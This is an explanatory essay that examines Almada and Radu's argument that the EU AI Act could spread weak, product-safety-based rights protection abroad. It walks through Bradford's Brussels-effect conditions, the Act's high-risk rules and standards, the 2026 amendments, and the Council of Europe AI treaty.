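# Almada and Radu's "Brussels Side-Effect" argument about the EU AI Act

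## The article, the Brussels effect and the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for some others and leaves most alone. From the start, the Commission also hoped the Act would shape AI rules outside Europe and spread European values. Earlier EU laws had gained influence abroad through the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the attraction of its market.

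Marco Almada and Anca Radu, in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), think that the Act will probably have a Brussels effect too, though a limited one. They worry about the content of the rules that would spread. The Act regulates AI with the tools of product safety law, and in their view those tools protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law poorly. (Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court.) Companies and countries that adopt the Act's rules would also adopt this weaker protection. Almada and Radu call this the Brussels Side-Effect.

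Almada and Radu argue that the AI Act can hinder the EU's wider aim of spreading its values. The article's subtitle, *How the AI Act Can Reduce the Global Reach of EU Policy*, is easily misread as a prediction that the Act itself will fail abroad. In their argument, the Act's own rules do spread outside the EU, at least those for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. The harmful side effect they describe could not occur if nobody outside the EU followed the Act, so evidence that the Act has not spread would count against one of their premises.

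In their introduction, Almada and Radu write of a "risk" of a side effect, but in the section on it they state more confidently that a Brussels effect "will produce" one. The cautious version is easier to defend because they were writing before the Act became law.

Almada and Radu were then at the Department of Law of the European University Institute in Florence. The German Law Journal received their manuscript on 9 June 2023 and accepted it on 7 August, four months before EU negotiators reached a political deal on the Act. Almada and Radu updated the article to reflect the compromise text of February 2024, and it appeared online on 19 February. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March and the Council did so on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The article therefore deals with a nearly final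 text, although the numbering changed before the Act was published. For example, the transparency rules that Almada and Radu cite as Article 52 are Article 50 of the adopted Act.

### Bradford's theory

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and the shorter *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford set out to explain how the EU can regulate world markets without negotiating a treaty or threatening anyone. She describes a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even where local law does not require it, and a de jure Brussels effect, in which other countries adopt laws modelled on EU rules.

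The de facto effect often leads to the de jure one. A company that exports to Europe has already paid to meet the EU's rules, so it lobbies its own government to adopt them and make its domestic competitors bear the same cost. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gave reasons besides lobbying why countries copy EU rules. The rules are precise and available in many languages, and copying them saves a country with few specialists the work of drafting its own.

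Bradford names five conditions for the effect:

- Market size: the EU market must be worth more to foreign firms than the cost of adapting to its rules. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles had little influence on US carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean makers with large European sales did adapt.
- Regulatory capacity: the jurisdiction needs the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them. Bradford noted in 2014 that many Asian economies were growing fast but would need time to build such institutions.
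- Stringency: the rules must be more demanding than those of other jurisdictions, so that a firm that meets them usually meets the others as well. In corporate governance the stricter law was American, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the EU could not set the pace.
- An inelastic target: whatever the law regulates must be unable to move away. Consumers stay in Europe when product rules tighten, whereas financial trading can shift to another city if the EU taxes it.
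- Non-divisibility: the firm must find it impossible, or too expensive, to keep one version for Europe and another for everyone else. Dow Chemical, for instance, announced that its entire production would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation.

Non-divisibility matters more than the other four conditions because, without it, a foreign firm can obey EU law in its European business and do as it likes elsewhere. Film distributors could do this with DVDs, whose region codes let them vary content and release dates by market. Law, as well as cost, can make a product or practice indivisible. In 2001, the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. US authorities had cleared the deal, but the Commission's decision ended it worldwide because two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe.

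Data protection is the standard success story of the Brussels effect. Bradford's 2014 article already described Google changing its data storage worldwide to suit European privacy rules, because it could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, strengthened this tendency. It requires companies to build privacy into the design of their products, and Bradford argues that they increasingly design to a single standard, with the EU, as the strictest regulator, setting the defaults. The GDPR and other EU digital laws have also influenced legislation around the world, which is the starting point of Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). However, Almada and Radu cite research on data protection in Brazil and China to argue that countries adapt what they borrow to their own legal frameworks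 and priorities.

Bradford's 2014 article describes the Brussels effect without judging whether strict rules are desirable, though it does present the effect as a counterweight to the "race to the bottom", in which countries cut their standards to attract business. Almada and Radu argue, however, that a law may be strict by product-safety standards, spread for that reason, and still protect people's rights less than its drafters intended. They conclude that scholars should track the spread of a legal instrument separately from the spread of the goals behind it.

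### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 prohibits some practices, such as AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm. Most of the Act deals with the next category, high-risk systems. Article 50 sets lighter duties for providers or users of certain systems, whatever the system's risk category. They must disclose some facts, for example that a system recognises emotions. For systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, the Act otherwise relies on voluntary codes and other laws, including the EU's general rules on product safety.

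The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which Almada and Radu cite, estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk. This estimate is only a rough guide to the adopted text, because it was based on the original proposal and lawmakers later added exemptions.

General-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, did not fit this scheme. A large language model has no single intended use by which to judge its risk. If a public authority builds a service for citizens on top of such a model, the authority becomes the provider of the new system but may be unable to change the underlying model. Parliament and the Council therefore agreed on separate rules, now in Chapter V of the Act. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to supply information, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose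 "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks. Under Article 51, a model can be placed in this group because of the amount of computation used to train it or because the Commission designates it.

For high-risk AI systems, such as software that reads job applications and produces a shortlist for recruiters, the EU borrowed the product safety framework it uses for toys and machinery. The law sets requirements that a product must meet before sale, the maker usually checks that the product meets them, and market authorities enforce them.

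The company that develops the software and sells it under its own name is the provider, and it bears most of the duties. It must first work out whether its product is high-risk. Under Article 6, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, AI can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, for which existing EU law already requires an outside safety check, or it can have a use listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of the annex covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, such systems are included because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

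A system on the list can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must write down its reasons before sale and show them to the authorities on request. The shortlisting tool would not qualify. In a worked example of a very similar product, the European Commission finds that no exemption applies because the system materially influences who gets considered.

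The provider then has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It needs a process for finding and reducing risks, and it must use suitable training data. For a hiring tool, this includes examining past recruitment records for bias. The provider must also write technical documentation, make the system log its operation, give employers adequate instructions, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Most of these requirements describe outcomes. For the practical detail, a provider can turn to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows these technical standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

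The provider of a hiring tool then carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside assessor. Article 43, in the Commission's edition of the adopted text, prescribes this "internal control" for every use in Annex III except biometrics. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that it designed the system as documented. Biometric systems need an independent assessor, known in EU law as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute specifications. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other uses. Once satisfied, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods, registers the system in an EU database and can start selling it.

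The provider's duties continue after the sale. Under Article 72 it must collect information on how the tool performs in use, and it must correct any failure to comply. Employers who use the tool also have some duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. National market surveillance authorities can investigate under Article 79, order corrections, and restrict the product or take it off the market, and the provider may face a fine. None of this binds providers of hiring tools yet. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports that a 2026 amendment moved the start of the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027.

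### Why the EU chose product safety law

A national parliament worried about AI and discrimination could pass a law on the subject. The EU, however, can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have given it no general power over fundamental rights. The Charter binds the EU institutions, but under Article 51(2) it gives the EU no new powers.

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. This was the broadest power available for a law covering AI in every sector. Almada and Radu write that the Act "shoehorns" rights protection into Article 114. Article 1 of the Act fits their description, since it puts improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI first, "while ensuring" a high level of protection of health, safety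 and fundamental rights. A few provisions, on biometric identification and risk assessment of individuals in policing, rest instead on Article 16 TFEU, the EU's specific power over personal data. The GDPR, the main precedent for the Brussels effect, also rests on Article 16, so it has a legal basis in rights that most of the AI Act lacks.

A measure adopted under Article 114 must have a real connection with the market, but Almada and Radu acknowledge that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the legislator's power broadly. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, goes further and argues that Article 114 has come to support a regulated market with public interests, above all fundamental rights, built into it. On that reading, a law based on Article 114 need not be weak on rights.

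The treaties explain why the Act had to be a market law, but Article 114 did not oblige the EU to use product safety law, which treats an AI system like a toy or a machine. Almada and Radu note that the EU has many methods of harmonisation and chose this one for practical reasons. It had decades of experience with product rules, which other countries already knew and often followed. It also had a system for coordinating national authorities when a dangerous product turns up, which might help it avoid the slow enforcement that has troubled the GDPR.

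## Why product safety law may protect rights poorly

Almada and Radu give three reasons to doubt that rules designed for toys and machinery can protect fundamental rights. The Act's definition of risk leaves out some harms, providers must turn vague legal duties into software, and private bodies write the standards that fill in the detail. They write that the Act's protection of rights "might be ineffective" if these criticisms hold, but they do not claim to have shown that it fails.

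### Harms that the risk formula misses

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Almada and Radu read this as product safety specialists usually do, by multiplying the two. On a severity scale of 1 to 10, a 1% chance of a harm rated 1 then gets the same score as a 0.1% chance of a harm rated 10. Providers use this definition under Article 9 when they judge whether the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights is acceptable.

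A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the AI Act's approach "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A court hearing a privacy case asks whether the interference had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary and proportionate. The low likelihood of an interference does not excuse it.

Some harms cannot be measured. Almada and Radu cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argued in 2019 that privacy protects a part of the self that no computation can capture. A job applicant may object to a program ranking her personality at all, even if the ranking is accurate and gets her the job, and there is no agreed scale for the severity of that harm. The Act's wording is more flexible than Almada and Radu suggest, because a "combination" need not be a multiplication and a provider could rate severity in words, though the provider would still need some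 basis for the rating. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes methods for managing risks to fundamental rights as less mature than those for health and safety.

Other harms are small but accumulate. Almada and Radu cite Burkhard Schafer's 2021 article on the cumulative effects of data use and a 2018 article by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues for this point. The 2018 article is about existential risk, so it supports the general idea but has little to do with rights.

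As an invented example, suppose a person is exposed to 50 AI systems, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a minor harm. Each provider assesses its own system and accepts the risk because it is small. But the person's chance of suffering at least one harm is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Real systems often share a model or training data, so their errors may not be independent. In the extreme case, all 50 systems fail the same people, so only 2% of people are harmed, but each of those people is harmed 50 times. For example, every employer's software might reject the same job applicant.

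Anyone who knew about all 50 systems could apply the formula to their combined effect, but the Act makes each provider assess its own system and gives nobody the task of adding up the results. Article 9 also limits each assessment to risks that the provider can reduce through the system's design or by supplying information. The 2026 amendments did not change the definition of risk.

### Providers as interpreters of the law

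The requirements for high-risk systems are extensive but abstract. For example, a provider must decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and then build a system that achieves it. Almada and Radu cite Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel and earlier work by Almada in concluding that providers in practice determine what the law requires of their software.

They also rely on Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes, who argued in 2014 that programmers cannot hard-code privacy law. A rule to delete a file after 30 days is easy to program, but a principle such as fairness requires judgement in each case. Large systems are also slow to change, so a provider's mistaken reading of the law could stay in place long after someone notices it.

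The hiring tool's provider, for example, might check for bias by testing whether the tool shortlists men and women at similar rates, and treat a gap below some figure as acceptable. EU equality law has no such general threshold. Under that law, an apparently neutral practice is discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. Every employer that buys the tool would adopt the provider's simpler test, probably without knowing it.

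Companies are the first to interpret any law addressed to them, including the GDPR. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III also check their own systems' compliance before sale. *The European Union's AI Act*, a book chapter on the adopted law, argues that many key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight.

The claim that errors are hard to correct once they are built into software is less certain. Companies update AI systems often, and changing a bias test may take little work. Mistaken interpretations seem more likely to persist because nobody outside the company notices them than because the software is hard to change.

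### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards could make interpretation less arbitrary, because providers would work from the same detailed text. Almada and Radu accept this but object to how the standards are made. Private bodies, or "quasi-private" ones for EU standards, write them in technical language and seldom open their discussions to the public. Almada and Radu cite Olia Kanevskaia on procedure in these bodies and Corinne Cath on human rights advocates in an internet standards organisation. They doubt that technical experts are the right people to specify rules on fundamental rights, and they think this way of making standards may also harm democracy and the rule of law.

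The work is also new to the standards bodies. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) write in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act.

Later events support the complaint about openness. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts involved in AI standard-setting and for the minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that it did not hold them. The group then told the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity" and said it may not interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements.

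The Commission does have some control. Seven of its officials were following the committee's work as non-voting observers, and the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It also decides whether a finished standard gains legal effect. In its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice relied on this supervision when it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

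Some public-interest groups do take part. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the AI standards, report in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to the first standard from the beginning. But delays have weakened public consultation. The deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft with a positive result at the consultation stage could skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

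EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed the standards on risk management, human oversight, bias and dataset quality as still in development. A draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went to consultation in May and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027.

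So far, these standards do little to define what respect for fundamental rights requires. EN 18286 helps a provider comply with Article 17 of the Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, control of the product's life cycle and documentation. Such a standard covers how a company organises its work and is unlikely to settle what counts as a fair hiring tool. The draft on bias comes closest to addressing a specific right, non-discrimination. The committee plans only a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights in general, and technical reports set no requirements.

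### The Act's own rights provisions

Defenders of the Act can reply that the adopted text is not purely a product safety law. It bans some practices, requires some users of AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, lets individuals complain and ask for explanations, and leaves data protection law in force. Almada and Radu discuss the bans and mention data protection law in passing, but they do not discuss the impact assessment or the rights to complain and to ask for an explanation, which were already in the February 2024 text they used.

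Article 5 bans certain practices, such as using emotion recognition at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers have already decided that these practices are unacceptable, so providers do not have to weigh the probability of harm against its severity. Almada and Radu treat the bans as the top tier of the Act's risk classification and mainly consider whether they will spread abroad.

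The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, increased the number of bans from eight to ten. The two new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even these bans borrow from product safety law. A provider that did not intend its system to generate such material violates them only if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

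Article 27 requires some deployers (the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to an ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool. The 2026 amendments eased the duty slightly by letting deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

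Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision. Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could learn what part an AI hiring tool played and the main elements of the decision. The amendments left both articles unchanged, but they allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to act on complaints about the systems it supervises.

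Article 2(7) keeps the GDPR in force, so an applicant can still ask for her data, challenge some fully automated decisions, complain to a data protection authority and go to court. The amendments kept this rule but widened an exception. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use the Act's special permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, provided the processing is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply. The change gives up some privacy in the hope of reducing discrimination.

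EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendments weaken the Act and make it normal to reopen hard-won protections. But the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) state that the aim is to ease compliance without lowering protection. In the rights provisions described here, the amendments add two bans, make one duty lighter, and keep the individual rights.

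### How much of the criticism remains

Almada, writing as Lasmar Almada, has since developed the critique with the law professor Nicolas Petit in the *Common Market Law Review*. In *The EU AI Act*, Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025) call the Act a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights protection, but argue that the combination can fail if it ignores structural differences between the two traditions.

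Almada and Petit organise the argument around three problems: technology changes faster than law, a law's categories affect which problems regulators notice, and institutions tend to continue as they began. In an early draft of *The EU AI Act*, they warned that combining product safety with rights protection could deliver too little of both. They suggested changes to the Act's text in that draft, whereas the published article discusses the Act's implementation and future laws.

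The Act's rights provisions are a weaker objection to this version of the critique than to the 2024 article. Article 85, for example, lets people complain about breaches that affect their rights, but the complaints go to market surveillance authorities, a kind of body the EU set up to deal with unsafe products.

The rights provisions do almost nothing about harms that accumulate. All 50 systems in the invented example may comply with the Act, in which case the person has no grounds for a complaint under Article 85. An impact assessment under Article 27 would not help much, since it covers one organisation's use of one system. The objection about harms that are hard to measure is weaker, because the bans deal with some of them without any calculation and courts can apply the Charter and the GDPR to others.

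Providers' interpretation of the law remains a problem, but a milder one. An explanation under Article 86 may help an applicant challenge a decision, and a court can reject the provider's reading of the law. But the explanation covers only one decision and comes from the employer, who may not know how the provider tested for bias. Equality bodies are better placed to find a pattern across thousands of applicants. Article 77 entitles them to the documentation they need for their work, although since the 2026 amendments they must request it through the market surveillance authority.

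None of these provisions changes who writes the standards, so the doubts about legitimacy remain. The Commission's final review is a real check, but the Commission compares each standard with abstract legal requirements. The practical damage may still be smaller than Almada and Radu fear, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only with the Act's requirements. A company whose hiring tool meets a future standard on bias could still lose a discrimination case. Inside the EU, a rejected applicant's protection therefore depends heavily on the courts and on equality and data protection law, which still apply alongside the Act.

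## How the weakness would spread abroad

The AI Act's weaknesses can reach other countries only if companies follow the Act outside the EU or governments copy it. Almada and Radu therefore test the Act against Bradford's five conditions before describing any harm.

### The five conditions

Market size is the easiest condition to meet. The EU has hundreds of millions of wealthy consumers, and its businesses and governments also buy AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. They compared three rough measures: Europe's share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20%), the EU's share of the software market (about 22%) and its share of world GDP (about 15%).

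Almada and Radu also think that the EU has enough regulatory capacity. They cite its long experience with product rules, the academic and industry experts the Commission consulted before proposing the Act, and the AI specialists EU bodies hired. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about the EU's expertise in AI. The 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is nearly impossible. The adopted Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

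Almada and Radu find the Act stricter than other countries' rules in its bans, its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its treatment of high-risk problems that product safety law already covers. For most other systems, the Act requires disclosure at most, and some countries go further, as China did in 2022 with its rules for recommendation algorithms. If a country also protects rights that the Act covers poorly, a company that complies with the Act would have to do more to comply there.

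Providers cannot avoid the Act by moving abroad, because it applies whenever someone uses a system's output in the EU. Large providers are also unlikely to give up the European market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive suggested the company might leave, but dropped the threat within a week. The high-risk label is easier to avoid, because providers themselves decide whether the exemption for listed systems applies. Developers of general-purpose models have less freedom, because they do not decide whether their models pose systemic risk.

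Non-divisibility varies most from one kind of AI to another. A company can withdraw a banned system from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. Systems made to order, including many for governments, already differ from customer to customer. General-purpose models are much harder to split into versions for different markets. They take so much data and computing power to train that most companies build on a model from one of a few large developers. A small company cannot make its own European version of such a model, and Almada and Radu think even the large developers may find a second version too expensive.

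According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a company decides whether to sell its EU version everywhere by comparing the profits each option would bring outside the EU. A company that sells one version must pay the running costs of compliance everywhere, and may lose customers who prefer a cheaper or less restricted product. Selling a separate version outside the EU avoids these costs there, but the company must then maintain a second product and make it comply with other countries' rules.

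Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU version of a company's hiring tool would earn €100 million outside the EU and cost €12 million to keep compliant there, leaving €88 million. A separate version for those markets would earn €103 million, but complying with local rules would cost €7 million and maintaining a second product €10 million, leaving €86 million. The company would therefore sell the EU version everywhere. If maintaining the second product cost only €4 million, the separate version would leave €92 million, and the company would sell both.

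The cost of a second version depends on how early in development it has to diverge from the first. Different rules on training data may force a company to train its system twice. Tesla, by contrast, restricted its driver-assistance system in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Article 10 of the Act may encourage providers to make separate versions of a system, because it requires training data to suit the place where people will use it. A provider that has to train its hiring tool on European data may find it natural to train another for Japan.

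Shared models also spread fewer of the Act's requirements abroad than Almada and Radu's argument might suggest. A company in Canada that builds a hiring tool on a compliant general-purpose model benefits from the developer's testing and documentation. But the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a tool used only in Canada, so the Act does not require the company to check it for bias, as Article 10 would in the EU.

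### Two forecasts and no new data

Almada and Radu base these findings on legal analysis and two forecasts from 2022: Siegmann and Anderljung's report, and Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings. Almada and Radu did not survey companies or collect other new data. Both forecasts were based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Engler called predictions of how companies would react "quite risky". According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, it was too soon to test the effect empirically even after the EU had adopted the Act.

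The three works differ on which rules companies will follow outside the EU:

| Rules for | Almada and Radu | Siegmann and Anderljung | Engler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Likely, as high-risk systems | Likely | Likely, though foreign companies and governments will influence the standards |
| Hiring and worker management | Likely, as high-risk systems | Plausible | Likely on international platforms, less so elsewhere |
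| Government uses, such as policing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| General-purpose models | Likely where they pose systemic risk | Likely for some | Not assessed |
| Banned practices | Unlikely | Mostly unlikely | Mostly unlikely |
| Chatbots that must identify themselves as AI | Unlikely | Possible, but weak | Likely on websites |

Almada and Radu's conclusion about high-risk AI is broader than the forecasts support. They write that the EU standard will "likely shape the governance of these applications worldwide", except for products that companies can easily vary by market. Engler expects many hiring tools to fit that exception, because developers already build separate models for different jobs, languages and regions. But he expects a strong effect on a platform such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users.

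The forecasts also weaken the argument that the Act's spread would harm rights. The rules most likely to spread are those for medical devices, machinery and toys, where many of the dangers are physical and product safety law works well. AI systems for policing and border control raise some of the most serious questions about rights, but companies have little reason to apply EU rules to those systems elsewhere. The side effect is therefore most plausible for general-purpose models and international hiring platforms.

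### How protection could fall

Almada and Radu describe two ways in which the Act's spread could weaken rights. The first follows from the de facto Brussels effect. The EU has a reputation for strict regulation, so companies, their customers and the public may take compliance with the Act as proof that a system respects rights. Developers would then concentrate on the Act's technical requirements and neglect values that are harder to specify. People might not notice the neglected risks until they had harmed someone.

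The second route follows from the de jure Brussels effect. Most countries could regulate AI through rights law, since they do not share the limits on the EU's powers. But a government with few AI specialists may leave the difficult technical choices to the EU and copy the Act, including its weaknesses. Almada and Radu consider this less likely than the first, because governments have alternatives.

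Both routes face an objection that follows from the stringency condition. If the Act is weak on rights, a company that follows it will not automatically comply with stronger rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison of profits assumes, as a simplification, that an EU-compliant product complies with every other country's law. Almada and Radu's own criticism of the Act gives a reason to doubt that assumption. A de facto Brussels effect also changes no law outside the EU, so a rejected applicant in a country with strong equality law can still sue, even if the hiring tool carries a European label.

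Almada and Radu recognise the difficulty. They reply that the Act's weakness on rights matters less in some applications, that the other conditions still hold, and that AI is so complex that people may not know in advance which rules are stricter. That complexity could lead a company to make a mistake, but it could equally lead a careful company to check local law. The argument from reputation is more persuasive because it concerns what people believe, but the evidence for it is thin. Almada and Radu support their claim that people will trust compliant systems by citing the worldwide spread of the CE mark, which does not show that people regard the mark as a guarantee of their rights.

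Lobbying is a more concrete way the weakness could spread. Engler expects LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, to oppose laws elsewhere that conflict with the Act, since LinkedIn would find it hard to run one network under two sets of rules. Such lobbying could stop a country from passing a stronger law. But Siegmann and Anderljung report that researchers have documented only one case of companies spreading EU rules through lobbying, which involved an environmental management scheme.

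"Reduced" protection also needs a baseline. Almada and Radu could mean lower protection than a country has now, lower than it would otherwise have adopted, or lower than the level the EU says it wants to spread. A country with no AI law that copies only the rules on testing and documentation probably improves on its current position. It is worse off only if the copy replaces a better law it would otherwise have passed, or if officials and courts start to treat compliance with the copy as sufficient. Almada and Radu do not identify a country or company in which either has happened, and could hardly have done so before the Act applied.

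Almada and Radu's claim is much easier to defend if the Act is judged by the EU's own aims. They argue that the EU has some responsibility for what happens when others copy its laws, because Article 3(5) of the Treaty on European Union requires it to promote its values in the wider world, and the Commission presented the Act as a way to do so. The EU can fall short of that standard even where the Act leaves people slightly better protected than before.

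The Act's technical requirements may also protect people less when a country copies them alone, because in Europe other laws and the courts fill some of the gaps. This strengthens the case for a side effect, but it also means that the harm depends heavily on whether the copying country has comparable laws.

### The Council of Europe treaty

Almada and Radu examine one case in detail, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, but its 46 member states include all 27 EU members. Almada and Radu hoped that the treaty could make up for the Act's weakness on rights, but feared that the EU would turn it into another means of spreading the Act's approach.

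Almada and Radu compared the Act with the draft treaty of December 2023. Under the Act, a system's risk category largely determines which rules apply. The draft instead applied principles such as equality, privacy, human dignity and accountability to every AI system within its scope, and used risk to decide what those principles required in practice.

The treaty's drafting committee was also developing an assessment method called HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Risk and Impact Assessment. The 2022 outline included criteria for identifying sensitive uses of AI, and then steps for assessing their effects, monitoring them regularly and providing access to remedies. Someone assessing a hiring tool would therefore consider the applicants and their rights as well as the tool's technical quality.

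Almada and Radu describe two ways the EU could avoid conflict between the treaty and the Act. It could take rights protection out of the Act and leave it to the treaty, or make the treaty more like the Act. They conclude that it chose the second. In November 2022, Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349 authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU. The Commission's draft negotiating instructions, in COM(2022) 414, called for a risk-based approach (point 11), full compatibility with the Act (point 12) and an important role for technical standards and certification (point 17). Almada and Radu also cite a Euractiv report that the Commission tried to delay the negotiations so that the Act could advance first.

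Almada and Radu acknowledge that this is political influence rather than a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term more broadly, to include influence through negotiations. The instructions are good evidence of what the EU wanted, but they do not show that the treaty would protect rights less, because a treaty can be compatible with the Act and still add protections the Act lacks.

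The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, three months after the article appeared. The final text keeps general principles on dignity and autonomy, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Article 14 requires remedies for violations of human rights, and Article 22 lets countries provide stronger protection. The treaty has no list of high-risk products and requires no conformity assessment before sale.

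The treaty still reflects the EU's preference for a risk-based approach. Its Article 1 allows countries to vary their measures according to the severity and probability of harm, the two elements in the Act's definition of risk. Technical standards and certification have no special role in the treaty's articles. In November 2024 the drafting committee adopted HUDERIA as non-binding guidance, so countries can meet their obligations without it. HUDERIA also considers probability, along with how serious a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

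The treaty is weakest on private companies. Article 3 applies the treaty's rules fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may either apply its principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. A country could therefore regulate a private employer's hiring tool much more lightly than a ministry's.

The EU did not push for that flexibility. Almada and Radu cite another Euractiv report that the EU was preparing to oppose an exemption for the private sector. They treat this as further evidence of the EU's ambition to shape AI rules worldwide. But it also complicates their account, because more EU influence on this point would probably have produced a stronger treaty. They say in a footnote that they will discuss the dispute in the conclusion, but they do not mention it there.

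The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign the treaty, on 5 September 2024. It binds only those that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU plans to implement it through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so the treaty is unlikely to correct the Act's weaknesses within the EU. Countries outside the EU can still implement it through their own rights law.

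## Responses from scholars and the record since 2024

Almada and Radu's article has drawn few direct replies. Most works that cite it give it a sentence or two, and some omit its main point. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), which compares policy in the EU, China and the United States, cites the article only for the forecast that the Act may become a standard abroad and leaves out the harm that Almada and Radu expected to follow. AI World's research digest, *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), is just as brief but includes the argument that the Act's spread could bring weaker protection than the EU wants.

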